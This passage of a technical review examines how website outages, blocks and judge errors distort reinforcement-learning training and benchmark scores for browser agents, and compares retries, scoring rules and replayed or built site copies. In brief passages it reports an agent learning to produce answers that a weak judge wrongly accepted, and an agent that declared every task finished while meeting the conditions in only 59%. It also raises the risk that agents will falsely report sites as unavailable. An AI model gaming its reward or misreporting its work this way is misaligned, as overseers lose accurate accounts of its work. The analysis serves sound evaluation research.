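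Standard multi-step GRPO also divides each trajectory's contribution by its number of steps, so an environment failure does more harm when it ends an attempt early than when it makes the attempt longer. For example, an advantage of −2.65 becomes −0.88 per step if a crash ends the attempt after three steps, but only −0.09 per step if slow pages prolong it to 30 steps.

Bai, Yang and colleagues divide by a constant 10 instead of the number of steps, which gives −0.26 per step for both the three-step and the 30-step attempt. Early crashes then matter less, but the 30-step attempt has ten times the total influence of the three-step one. They made the change because failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so the standard method weakened the penalty on each step of a failure. Test scores barely changed, but attempts became shorter. OpenWebRL also doesn't divide by step count,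 so a long attempt that fails near the end because of the website has a large effect on its training.

### How OpenWebRL scores an environment failure

Whether the −2.65 affects the model depends on how the software handles a broken attempt. OpenWebRL records why each attempt ended. If the cause was an environment error, it sets the judge's score to 0 without calling the judge, and the reward is normally 0 too. It does the same when an attempt runs out of steps.

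When the judge times out or the training infrastructure fails, OpenWebRL can mask the trajectory instead, so its actions don't affect the update. Yang and colleagues don't specify which of the recorded reasons lead to masking. A dead sandbox presumably counts as an infrastructure failure, but a page that never loads could fall under either rule.

They also don't say whether a masked trajectory still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation. If it counts as a 0, the broken trajectory in the example gets no penalty, but the seven sound ones each still get an advantage of +0.38 from the false contrast with it. If the program leaves it out, the other seven have equal rewards, so their advantages are all 0 and dynamic sampling can discard the group.

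Masking can't help when the software doesn't detect the failure. A page that denies access may load without an error, and the agent may then browse without progress until its steps run out or report that the information is unavailable. The rules or the judge give that attempt a 0. Yang and colleagues manually checked 100 failed test attempts on Online-Mind2Web and attributed 51 to access and environment problems. Those attempts ran without the commercial browser service that handles CAPTCHAs in their official tests. The training tasks excluded many unstable sites, so these problems probably caused a smaller share of failures in training, but that share could still have been large.

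Slow pages can make a web agent run out of steps, much as a language model training on mathematics can reach its length limit before finishing an answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that penalising these unfinished answers acts as reward noise, and that masking them helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. Nobody seems to have tested whether masking also helps with web agents' attempts cut short by slow pages.

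Another approach is to store trajectories and train on them later. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes a system that alternates between collecting attempts and training on stored ones, and says this decouples environment noise from the updates. Separating the phases keeps a slow site from stalling the training step and allows time to filter the data. But storing a trajectory does not correct its reward if a crash caused it to be recorded as 0.

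### Learning only from successes

WebGym trains only on successful trajectories, so it never penalises a sound one. In the example with eight attempts, the model trains on the seven successes, and the broken attempt is left out. Bai and colleagues chose this method mainly because training was more stable without penalties for failed attempts, though they expected that adding penalties would improve the results.

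The method still loses runs that would have succeeded if the website had not failed, and this biases training if some kinds of runs fail this way more often than others. With 0/1 rewards, the method is the plain policy gradient, so the calculations for unreliable sites and long trajectories apply unchanged. Training raises the probability of the short trajectories that survive, which lowers the relative probability of all others, including sound long ones.

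Noise can also affect which steps WebGym trains on. To discourage the agent from repeating useless clicks, WebGym drops any step after which the screenshot stays the same, even in a successful trajectory. This raised the best test score from 33.0% to 34.5%. But on a slow page, the screenshot can also stay the same after a correct click or a sensible decision to wait, and the rule would remove those steps too.

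In direct comparisons, GRPO did better than learning only from successes. Yang and colleagues started both methods from the same model. The success-only agent's test score, which left out aborted tasks, fell below 30% during training, while the GRPO agent passed 50%. The success-only version also lacked dynamic sampling, so the two runs differed in more than their use of failures.

On WebGym's test tasks, Bai, Yang and colleagues compared GRPO with RAFT++, a method suited to their system that trains only on successful attempts. GRPO reached 45.4% and RAFT++ 39.3% with one version of the model, and 44.4% and 40.5% with another. They attribute most of the difference to the information in failed attempts, but they ran no experiment to isolate that cause. WebGym's original success-only training reached 42.9%, only 2.5 points below GRPO's higher score.

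These results suggest that the model gains more from training on real mistakes than it loses from training on false ones. They don't show how much it loses, because neither team varied the rate of environment failures while keeping the method the same.

### What happened in training

Agents have improved a great deal on live websites despite the noise. OpenWebRL first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 412 successful trajectories from a larger model, then trained it with GRPO on about 2,200 tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

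| Stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| After GRPO | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |

GRPO added 13.9 to 20.0 points on each benchmark, far more than the usual difference of a few points between runs. An 8-billion-parameter version's average score rose from 56.7% to 68.7% in the same stage. The official tests used the commercial browser service, so conditions were noisier in training than in these tests.

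Yang and colleagues also repeated the training without dynamic sampling. The agent improved more slowly, and both the training reward and the test score became less stable. They attribute this to the number of mixed groups varying between updates. With dynamic sampling, the program keeps collecting attempts until it has 48 mixed groups, which takes more browser time per update. The experiment shows that a steady supply of mixed groups helps training, but it doesn't test whether the filter removes environment noise.

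Getting enough groups with differing rewards takes many extra trajectories. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000, while 90 iterations with 48 groups of five use 21,600. The updates used 40% of the trajectories, or 62% if the 54,000 includes those collected for a later stage of 50 iterations with longer attempts. Most of the unused trajectories were presumably in groups with identical rewards.

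The agent's written reasoning changed as well. Yang and colleagues searched it for phrases about CAPTCHAs, denied access and similar barriers. The share of steps with such phrases rose from 14.2% to 23.7% during training, and the average length of those steps grew from 273 to 440 tokens. The agent may have learned to recognise barriers and work around them, or it may simply have met more of them. The count doesn't show whether the extra reasoning led to more successes.

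In WebGym, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on the test tasks. Bai and colleagues ran one of their earlier training set-ups twice. The two runs' scores were far apart at first but converged after about 24,000 trajectories. Their best score was 34.5%, plus or minus 0.4 points.

Bai, Yang and colleagues cite this agreement as a reason to run each of their own experiments only once, but two runs are weak support for that. If the runs peaked 0.8 points apart, the true standard deviation between runs could be anywhere from 0.25 to 18 points. Smoothing in the published curves also hides some of the variation. The two runs used success-only training, while the later experiments use GRPO. Comparing the runs would not reveal noise that lowered both equally.

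WebGym's 1,167 test tasks give a rough idea of which differences in score are large enough to trust. If results vary between attempts about as much as Weblica-8B's do on Online-Mind2Web, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, before any variation between training runs. GRPO's 6.1-point advantage over RAFT++ is more than four times that standard error. Its 2.5-point advantage over WebGym's original result is less than twice the standard error, and both scores in that comparison are the highest points of their curves, which tend to include some good luck.

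### What the theory of noisy rewards assumes

Researchers have studied a similar problem in training language models on mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker sometimes misjudges an answer. It may reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). An environment failure acts as a false negative because it gives a sound trajectory a reward of 0.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with both kinds of error. Their key quantity is

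J = 1 − (false-negative rate) − (false-positive rate)

If p is the share of wrong answers that the model gives to a question, it changes over time according to

dp/dt = −η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ(p)

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, so the noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. If J is zero, nothing improves on average, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. Training a small model on Python problems with artificial errors gave the same pattern.

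If environment failures are the only source of noise, J is 1 − δ, so learning should continue as long as the website works some of the time. If a site blocks every attempt, J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

The noise matters most near the end of training. Without false negatives, the error rate p shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so cutting the remaining errors to a tenth requires about three times as much total training time. With false negatives, p shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and the same improvement requires ten times as much. This is because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies each mistake when the model rarely makes one. Steady false negatives keep the standard deviation from falling, which weakens that effect.

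In the analysis by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025), the noise permanently lowers the success rate that training can reach. Their version of GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise weakens the reward but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the model settles closer to the original model. *TinyV* (2025) proves that, with the same kind of penalty, false negatives reduce how much the model can learn in each GRPO step. OpenWebRL and AsyncWebRL don't use this penalty, so the analysis by Rad and colleagues fits them better on this point.

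Both analyses assume that the error rates don't depend on which correct answer the model gives. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates vary between questions but not between correct answers to the same question. For browser agents, this means that one site may be less reliable than another, but all correct ways of using the same site must be equally likely to fail. The 1% failure chance per step violates that assumption, since a 30-step solution fails more often than a 10-step one. The result that noise changes only the speed of learning therefore doesn't apply to the bias towards short trajectories.

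The same assumption can fail for false positives, with worse results. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the training reward rose while the test score fell. The agent had learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted. An agent can't exploit environment failures this way because they only take rewards away.

If the failure rates are known, the training program can correct for them. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the checker's error rates and adjust the update, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. For the plain policy gradient with environment failures, the equivalent correction would divide the weight of each recorded success by the probability of finishing that trajectory without an environment failure. With a 1% failure chance per step, a 10-step success would have a weight of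 1.11 and a 30-step success a weight of 1.35. This would remove the bias towards short trajectories on average, but it requires a good estimate of the failure rate for each kind of trajectory, and it can't recover the trajectories lost to failures.

### Rewards that the agent can't influence

An older line of theory treats the outside world as the source of noise. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) studies problems in which part of the state is exogenous, meaning it changes in ways the agent's actions can't affect. Its example is a mobile phone network, where an agent adjusts the settings but the number of customers depends on news, events and traffic.

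They assume that the reward is a sum of two parts:

r = r_exo + r_end

Here r_exo depends only on the exogenous state, while r_end can also depend on the agent's actions. Since the agent can't change r_exo, a program can subtract it, and the best policy for what remains is also the best policy for the original problem. Subtracting it reduces the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value if

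Var(B_exo) > −2 × Cov(B_exo, B_end)

where B_exo and B_end are the totals of the two parts over an attempt. If the two totals are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and removing the exogenous part always helps. It can hurt if they tend to move in opposite directions, because they then partly cancel out in the original reward.

A website outage is exogenous if the agent did nothing to cause it, but it doesn't add a fixed amount to the reward. If r is the reward without an outage, and F is 1 when the website fails and 0 otherwise, the recorded reward is r × (1 − F). An outage removes the whole reward from a successful trajectory but doesn't change the reward of an unsuccessful one, so the program has no separate term to subtract. A penalty for the loading time of the start page would fit the theory, because it would apply to every attempt whatever the agent did next. If a website blocks the agent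 because of its behaviour, the block isn't exogenous.

GRPO does something similar when it subtracts the group's mean, which removes the effect of any condition that changes the reward for every attempt at a task equally. If an outage stops all eight attempts, their advantages are 0, so the outage adds no false training signal. Simultaneous failures therefore can do less harm to GRPO than the same number of scattered failures, even though they make a benchmark score less reliable. But the outage has to affect the whole group. If it begins after four attempts have succeeded and stops the other four, those four each get an advantage of −1, although the agent made no mistake in any of them.

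## Which failures should count against the agent?

Giving an attempt a zero when the website caused the failure misdirects training and lowers the agent's test score. An evaluator can limit the damage by identifying these attempts and treating them separately. But many failures have more than one cause, and an evaluator who excuses too many of them will overstate what the agent can do.

### How OpenWebRL records a failure

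Yang and colleagues' OpenWebRL software records why each attempt ended. Four of the reasons describe what the agent did: it called "done", ran out of steps, wrote too long a response or kept making formatting errors. The other three are an error while the browser carried out an action, a failed sandbox and a failed start-up.

The software also logs any error trace and the response time, memory use, uptime and request count of the server that controls the browser. These records help with ambiguous cases such as timeouts. A test attempt may last up to 600 seconds, an average of 20 seconds for each of 30 steps. A slow website or a slow model can use up that time, so the timeout alone doesn't show which was responsible.

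A termination reason records how an attempt ended, which may differ from why it failed. For instance, if a website blocks the agent and the block goes undetected, the attempt can be logged as running out of steps.

Yang and colleagues report two scores. They use the second to estimate how well the agent performs without a paid browser service, but the scores also differ in other ways.

| | Official score | Score without aborted tasks |
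|---|---|---|
| Browser | Commercial service that solves CAPTCHAs | The team's own sandboxes |
| Blocked or disconnected attempts | Stay in the score | Left out |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0 |
| Judge | The model each benchmark recommends | GPT-4.1 |

The temperature alone could move the score by several points. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) reports that a browser agent scored 61.4% on WebVoyager at temperature 0 and 68.5% at 0.7. At temperature 0, the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same click. A gap between OpenWebRL's two scores therefore can't show how much the aborted tasks matter.

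### What reviewers find in failed attempts

To see why the agent failed, Yang and colleagues read through 100 failed attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, made by several versions of the agent without the commercial browser service. They gave each failure one category:

- 51 came from access and environment issues, such as pages that did not load, refused access or showed a CAPTCHA.
- 27 came from weak reasoning or missing knowledge, such as forgetting one of several product requirements.
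- 13 came from misreading the page or clicking the wrong element.
- 9 came from unclear tasks or, in a few cases, a mistake by the judge.

With a sample of 100, access and environment issues could plausibly account for anywhere from 41% to 61% of the agent's failures. Their share of all attempts is smaller. If the agent failed half of its attempts, these issues would account for about a quarter of all attempts. Not all of those attempts would have succeeded on a working site. Yang and colleagues observed that the agent was typically following a reasonable strategy, but it could still have made a mistake later.

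The share of failures caused by websites also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose websites spoil 10% of attempts for every agent. Those attempts make up 16% of failures for an agent that solves 40% of undisturbed tasks, and 53% for one that solves 90%.

Han found a similar pattern by taking the best result for each of 100 live-site tasks over many runs. The agent answered about 55 tasks correctly at least once. Sixteen sites were unreachable from Han's network, and in 13 tasks the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition. Only about seven tasks failed because the agent lacked a skill or made a wrong decision. Repeated attempts had removed many of the agent's occasional mistakes, but not the unreachable sites or outdated answers.

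Other reviews report far lower shares. *ProbeAgent* (2026) classified 940 failures in controlled environments and attributed 3.1% to the test software. *Fara-1.5* (2026), an error analysis of four computer-use models, reports environment failure rates of 2.4% to 4.6%. But it can count several errors in one attempt, whereas Yang and colleagues chose a single cause for each failure. The browser service and the choice of tasks can also change the figure, so 51% is not a general estimate for the live web.

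### Failures with two causes

Choosing a single cause of a failure is hard when the website and the agent both contribute. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) asks reviewers to find the first consequential error. This is the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the chance of finishing the task in the remaining steps. Reviewers don't count harmless exploration as an error, and they send unclear cases to a second review.

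In the keyboard example, the first consequential error is the click on a list that had not yet re-sorted, so under this rule the failure counts against the agent. A reviewer who looked for the first abnormal event would blame the slow server instead. Both descriptions are accurate, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which one determines the score.

One possible test is whether a competent person could have recovered. Kara and colleagues apply this test to the faults they create in WAREX, expecting the agent to refresh the page as a person would. Under this test, giving up after one temporary server error counts against the agent, but being stopped by a permanent block does not. However, the software running the agent can hide whether the agent would have recovered. OpenWebRL retries the first page load several times before the agent sees anything, so its score is little evidence of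 how the agent itself would handle a failed start page.

An evaluator can also give credit for reporting a problem correctly. In WebTailBench, the benchmark introduced in *Fara-7B* (2025), an agent gets full credit for correctly reporting that a booking is sold out. This works when the judge can confirm the report from the screenshots. It would be riskier with blocked pages, because an agent could learn to claim that a site was unavailable whenever a task was hard.

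### Three scoring rules

When the software labels an attempt as aborted, the evaluator can count it as a failure, leave it out or retry it. Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks. It succeeds in 40, and the software labels 20 of the others as aborted. Ten of those labels are correct, but the other ten attempts failed because of the agent's own mistakes, such as clicking through the same pages repeatedly until the time limit.

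| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every failure | 40/100 | 40% |
| Leave out all 20 labelled attempts | 40/80 | 50% |
| Leave out only the 10 real environment failures | 40/90 | 44% |

The first rule measures what a user would have experienced that day in the same browser set-up. It needs no labels, but it counts the website's faults against the agent. The second excludes those faults, but also excludes ten of the agent's own mistakes. The third avoids both problems, but someone has to check the labels.

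Retrying the 20 labelled tasks until each attempt finishes would give a score between 44% and 50%. If the agent makes the same mistake every time on the ten mislabelled tasks, those tasks keep aborting and eventually count as failures, so the score is 44%. If the mistakes are random, each retry gives the agent another chance to avoid them, and the score rises to 50%.

### The assumption behind leaving tasks out

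Even with perfect labels, leaving out aborted tasks gives the correct score only if the agent would otherwise have solved them at the same rate as the rest. In the example, it would have had to solve four or five of the ten tasks that the websites spoiled. If the ten were difficult shopping tasks and the agent would have solved only one, its score without environment failures would have been 41%. If they were easy and it would have solved nine, its score would have been 49%.

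Retrying aborted tasks handles this problem better because it keeps them in the benchmark. Suppose half of the tasks are on reliable sites, where the agent solves 60%. The other half are on shops that abort half of all attempts at random, and the agent solves 30% of these tasks when the shop works. If every site worked, the agent would score 45%. Counting every failure gives 37.5%, and leaving out aborted tasks gives 50%, because that removes half of the harder tasks. With up to five retries the score is 44.8%, since nearly every shopping task eventually gets an attempt that isn't aborted.

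Neither method works if the agent causes the aborted attempts. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and a the chance that it aborts. With up to r retries, the chance of success on that task is

s × (1 − a^(r+1)) / (1 − a)

As r grows, this approaches s/(1 − a), the score when aborted attempts are left out. Suppose a careful agent is never blocked and solves 45% of its tasks. A hasty agent clicks so quickly that sites block 30% of its attempts, and it solves 40% overall. Counting every failure ranks the careful agent first. Leaving out blocked attempts, or retrying them five times, gives the hasty agent 57% and reverses the ranking.

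Websites may block an agent based on its behaviour, and smaller models can cause errors that larger ones avoid. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) sorts the errors that remained after up to ten retries per task. One kind affected up to 11 tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model but none for models with 9 billion or more. An evaluator should therefore compare how often each agent's attempts abort before leaving out aborted tasks. Very different rates under the same conditions suggest that the agents play a part, though similar rates don't prove that the websites are responsible.

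### How Fara-7B and MolmoWeb use retries

*Fara-7B* allows up to five retries, and only after an environment error such as a dropped connection or a page-load timeout. Each retry starts in a fresh browser session. An attempt gets no retry if the agent stops with a wrong answer or uses up its 100 steps. A task that still can't finish after the retries counts as wrong. The same rules apply to every model in the comparison, and each score is an average over three runs.

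Gupta and colleagues allow up to ten retries per trajectory for environment errors. They too count a task as failed if it doesn't finish within those retries, and they average results over three to five runs. They define an environment error less precisely, so their rule would be harder for another team to apply.

Adding retries to the system that generates Fara-7B's training data raised the system's WebVoyager success rate from 49% to 53%. If the retries recovered every attempt lost to a random fault, the gain would imply that such faults affected about 7.5% of attempts. This estimate is rough because chance could account for some of the four-point gain.

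Retries help less when the cause of the failure persists. A second attempt from a blocked address will probably be blocked too. In the same data-generation system, switching to Browserbase, a commercial service that runs the browsers, raised the success rate from 9% to 35% for shopping trajectories and from 3% to 11% for flight trajectories. Retries also can't fix faults in the task itself. In the *Structured Distillation* tests, some tasks failed for every model because an item was missing from the site's catalogue.

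### The objection to retries

Kar and colleagues object to retry-based evaluation because it selectively discards failures that the evaluator attributes to the environment. In their Weblica tests, they instead report pass@k, which they consider a more reliable estimate and more transparent about computing effort. With k = 1, every failure counts, including those caused by websites.

Retries do hide some of the agent's effort. An agent limited to 100 steps per attempt could take up to 600 steps with five retries and 1,100 with ten, though most aborted attempts probably end early. The hasty agent also shows how selective retries can inflate a score.

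But pass@k does not solve the attribution problem. For k above 1, one success outweighs any failed attempts, whether the agent or the website caused them, and a user who can't tell which attempt succeeded would not get the full benefit of the extra attempts. Pass@1 avoids both problems, but its score depends on both the agent's ability and the condition of the websites on the day of the test.

Retries are better for estimating an agent's ability on working websites, provided that the retry rule is narrow and the evaluator applies it to all agents. Publishing each task's first result and number of retries would answer much of the objection. Readers could then calculate the score with every failure counted and see whether one agent needed more retries than another.

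### When the verdict is wrong

Judge errors are separate from environment failures. The website may work and the agent may finish the task, but the judge or checking program still records a failure. Retrying the task doesn't correct that verdict, and it discards a successful attempt.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every attempt from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure.

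They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The evaluator had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of cases, and the task was broken in 4.7%. Another 3.3% remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Environment | Failures checked | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Self-hosted sites | 23 | 5 | 0 |
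| VisualWebArena | Self-hosted sites | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Live websites | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the program that compared answers rejected the list. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Dong and colleagues call the second case a broken task, but it would count as an environment failure in OpenWebRL. All five wrong verdicts on live websites were of this second kind, and all eight on WebArena and VisualWebArena were evaluator errors like the first. The samples are small, but they suggest that self-hosting the sites removes the false failures caused by live websites and leaves those caused by evaluators.

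The labels were uncertain too. On the 104 attempts that all four sets of reviewers examined, the share of evaluator verdicts that each set considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. These attempts were harder than average because they included every case on which the two models disagreed. Without screenshots, one model found 8 evaluator errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

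Slow pages can also mislead reviewers. The most common genuine failure, at 29.5%, was an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Dong and colleagues suggest that software could detect this pattern, but warn that it would also flag pages that were still loading.

The audit can't be used to correct a benchmark score, because it covered only failures. If an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of its failures are evaluator errors, fixing those errors would add 6.4 points. But the evaluator may also have given the agent credit for tasks it didn't complete.

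### Judges that pass too much

False successes are common when a language model acts as the judge. AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks. Yang and colleagues list results for several judges. Precision is the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of real successes that it identifies. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of reported successes to real ones.

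| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported successes per real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.3% | 1.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 76.3% | 1.10 |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58.0% | 0.77 |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | 72.8% | 72.5% | 1.00 |

The first two judges are older models, and current ones may do better. In the last row, OpenWebRL's judge reported almost exactly the right number of successes, but 27% of those were false, and it missed about as many real ones. These errors cancel out in a benchmark score, but in training each one gives a trajectory the wrong reward.

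A lenient judge can change a score more than retries do. The Fara-7B model scored 73.5% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's GPT-4o judge. When human reviewers at Browserbase checked separate attempts by the same model on the same tasks, they found a success rate of 62%. The judge would have had to pass 30% of the failures to produce that gap, even if it never rejected a real success. Changes in the websites between the two sets of attempts may have contributed, but random variation between runs is too small to explain 11.5 points.

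Official labels can also be wrong. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that explores the software to check what an agent did. On OSWorld, this judge passed 28 attempts that the official evaluator had failed, and the official evaluator was wrong on about 18 of them.

### Checking success from event logs

An experimenter who controls the website can score agents without a judge. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six mock sites that record each meaningful action, such as adding a given item to the basket, as an event. Each of the 152 tasks has a list of required events and values. A rail task, for example, has seven conditions covering the cities, date, train, fare, basket and payment. An agent that picks the wrong fare but meets the other six conditions scores 0.

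The log also shows whether an agent's own report is reliable. GPT-5.6-luna, run with the OpenManus agent software, declared every task finished but met the conditions in only 59% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, run with OpenHands, failed to declare the task finished in 18 of its 87 successful attempts. OpenWebRL would give those 18 a reward of 0, because it calls the judge only after the agent declares that it is done.

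Scoring with event logs still depends on correct success conditions. In *ProbeAgent*, a manual check of 20 automatically scored environments found a wrong expected value in one and an ambiguous output format in five others. Outsiders also can't use the method on most live websites, because they can't add events to the site's code. Emelyanov and colleagues' mock sites have no bot defences, real payments or changing content.

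A log can show that a required event is missing, but not why. Emelyanov and colleagues score an attempt 0 if it exceeds the time limit and treat this as a normal result. That is reasonable on a local site that responds reliably. On a live shop, an outage and a wrong click could leave the same event missing from the log, and the evaluator would need screenshots and network records to tell them apart.

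## Can copies of websites replace live ones in training and testing?

Experimenters who control a website can prevent most environment failures instead of trying to recognise them afterwards. They can either replay recorded responses from a real site or build a new site that imitates a real one or has invented content. Both methods make attempts easier to repeat but leave out parts of the web that the agent will encounter in use.

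### How Weblica replays a website

A browser sends many requests to load a page. A replay program records each request with its response. When the browser later sends the same request, the program returns the recorded response without contacting the website. Kar and colleagues credit World of Bits, a 2017 project, with an early version of this method for very simple tasks. Their system, Weblica, applies it to thousands of ordinary sites.

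The main difficulty is that a browser rarely sends exactly the same request twice. A search request might contain the words "wireless keyboard", a session token and the current time. Only the search words affect the results, but a program that looks for an exact match won't find one because the token and the time have changed. This is called a cache miss, and it can leave part of the page empty.

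Weblica finds and removes such parameters automatically:

1. A 32-billion-parameter agent attempts a task on the live site while Playwright records all the traffic.
2. The software plays the session back and lists the requests that have no stored match.
3. It pairs each of these with the most similar recorded request, which reveals the parameters that changed.
4. It writes rules for that site that strip those parameters before matching. It also invents responses for requests that don't affect the page, such as visitor statistics.
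5. It replays the session with the network cut off and keeps the task only if the agent still completes it.

Kar and colleagues reduced a collection of tasks on 146,000 websites to 15,600 replayable tasks. The last filtering step removes broken recordings, but also every task the recording agent couldn't solve. The remaining tasks are therefore ones a fairly capable model can already do, on sites that record cleanly.

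A rule can also strip too much from a request. If it drops the page number, an agent that asks for the second page of results will get the first page again. The final check would miss this error if the recorded session never went beyond the first page.

### What a recording leaves out

Suppose the keyboards were sorted by price during the recorded visit to a shop. An agent in training may filter them by rating first, but the program has no response for that request, so the page doesn't update and the attempt may fail. Unlike a random timeout, this failure happens every time the agent takes that route, so training would favour the recorded route even though the other is just as sensible.

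A recording also has no server to store the changes an agent makes. If the agent adds a kettle to the basket on a live shopping site, the kettle is there the next time the browser requests the basket. A replay can return only the basket from the recorded visit. Kar and colleagues give tasks that change stored data as one reason for generating websites as well as recording them.

Finally, a recording doesn't receive later updates. This makes it useful for comparing two agents tested months apart, but the real site may have a new layout by then. The copy can also break as time passes. For example, a date picker that opens on the current month may request data that nobody recorded, unless the software keeps the browser's clock set to the time of the recording.

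### Built copies

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built replicas of 11 popular services, including Amazon, Uber and Gmail. They fixed all prices, stock levels, messages and clock times. The agent starts each task logged in and faces no CAPTCHAs.

Each REAL site keeps its data in the browser's local storage, so two agents in separate browsers can't interfere with each other's baskets. Clearing the storage returns the site to its starting state. For tasks that change this data, a program compares the storage before and after the attempt, so it can check a booking without a judge.

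Experimenters can also introduce faults deliberately, such as network delay on any of the sites or a failure to find a driver on the Uber replica. Every agent then encounters the same fault at the same point, which isn't guaranteed on a live site.

Building sites by hand limits their number. Kar and colleagues had a coding agent generate about 2,800 small websites, of which 2,560 were for training, with 44,227 tasks. Each site exercises a particular skill, such as choosing a date or filling in a form. The software also picks a random type of business and visual style for each site, because the sites otherwise looked alike.

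These sites run on local machines, and an action takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before. Training overall became only 30–40% faster, since running and updating the model also takes time. The speed also has a drawback, because an agent that always sees fully loaded pages gets no practice in recognising when a page is still loading.

When coding agents copy websites, they make mistakes that people notice easily. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 replicas of real websites, built by coding agents and checked by volunteers. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. Each site went through two or three rounds of review, and each round took one to two hours, so checking the whole collection took roughly 300 to 900 hours.

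Replicas can also include a database. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots and adds a programming interface for checking what the database contains. WebHarbor's sites have databases too, and about a third of its 3,518 tasks require logging in, but its maps and live tickers are simplified or static.

### Realism, reproducibility and scale

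In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier benchmarks could not be realistic, reproducible and easy to scale at the same time. Live sites are realistic but keep changing. Self-hosted sites such as WebArena's are reproducible but have no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. Both usually need a lot of manual work.

WebForge uses four AI agents to plan a task, build a website for it, improve the site and check that the task is solvable. The third agent adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and simulated delays. The fourth carries out the intended solution in a real browser and rejects the task if the solution fails or needs more than 50 steps. In total, 934 of the 1,260 generated tasks passed.

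In one task, the agent has to book a wedding venue on a Saturday in May when the price is low and the white roses are in full bloom. It must compare a colour-coded price calendar with a chart of flowering times and add a 10% service fee mentioned on another page. A wrong total could come from misreading the calendar or missing the fee, but not from an overnight price change, because the copy's prices are fixed.

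Yuan and colleagues say that WebForge resolves the three-way conflict, but it still gives up some realism. Its sites are static files with at most a few hundred products, and they can't offer live flight availability, several users editing one document, or data that a server stores between sessions. The experiments also don't compare the same sites with and without the added disturbances, so they don't show how much the disturbances matter. Bai and colleagues made that comparison in StressWeb, where every type of disturbance lowered scores.

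### Do copies rank agents in the same order?

A copy can be used for testing if it ranks agents in the right order, even if their scores differ from those on the live site. *WebHarbor* compares four agents on the live WebVoyager benchmark and on replicas of the same sites. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
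| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

The models rank in the same order on the live sites and the replicas, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the gaps between their scores differ. Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by 1.7 on the replicas.

*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores on replicas to fewer outdated tasks and access restrictions. If these had ruined the same share of attempts for every agent, all four scores would have risen by the same factor, but GPT-5.1's rose by 34% and Orchard-4B's by 6%. The live sites may have blocked some agents more than others, or the replicas may be easier in ways that help some agents more. The live tests may also have differed between agents, since the score for Qwen3-VL-4B comes from the OpenWebRL team.

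The evidence for WebForge is weaker. Yuan and colleagues point out that Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 series rank in the same order on WebForge as on a benchmark from the company Browser Use. But the order of three agents would match by chance one time in six, and the two benchmarks tested different versions of GPT-5.

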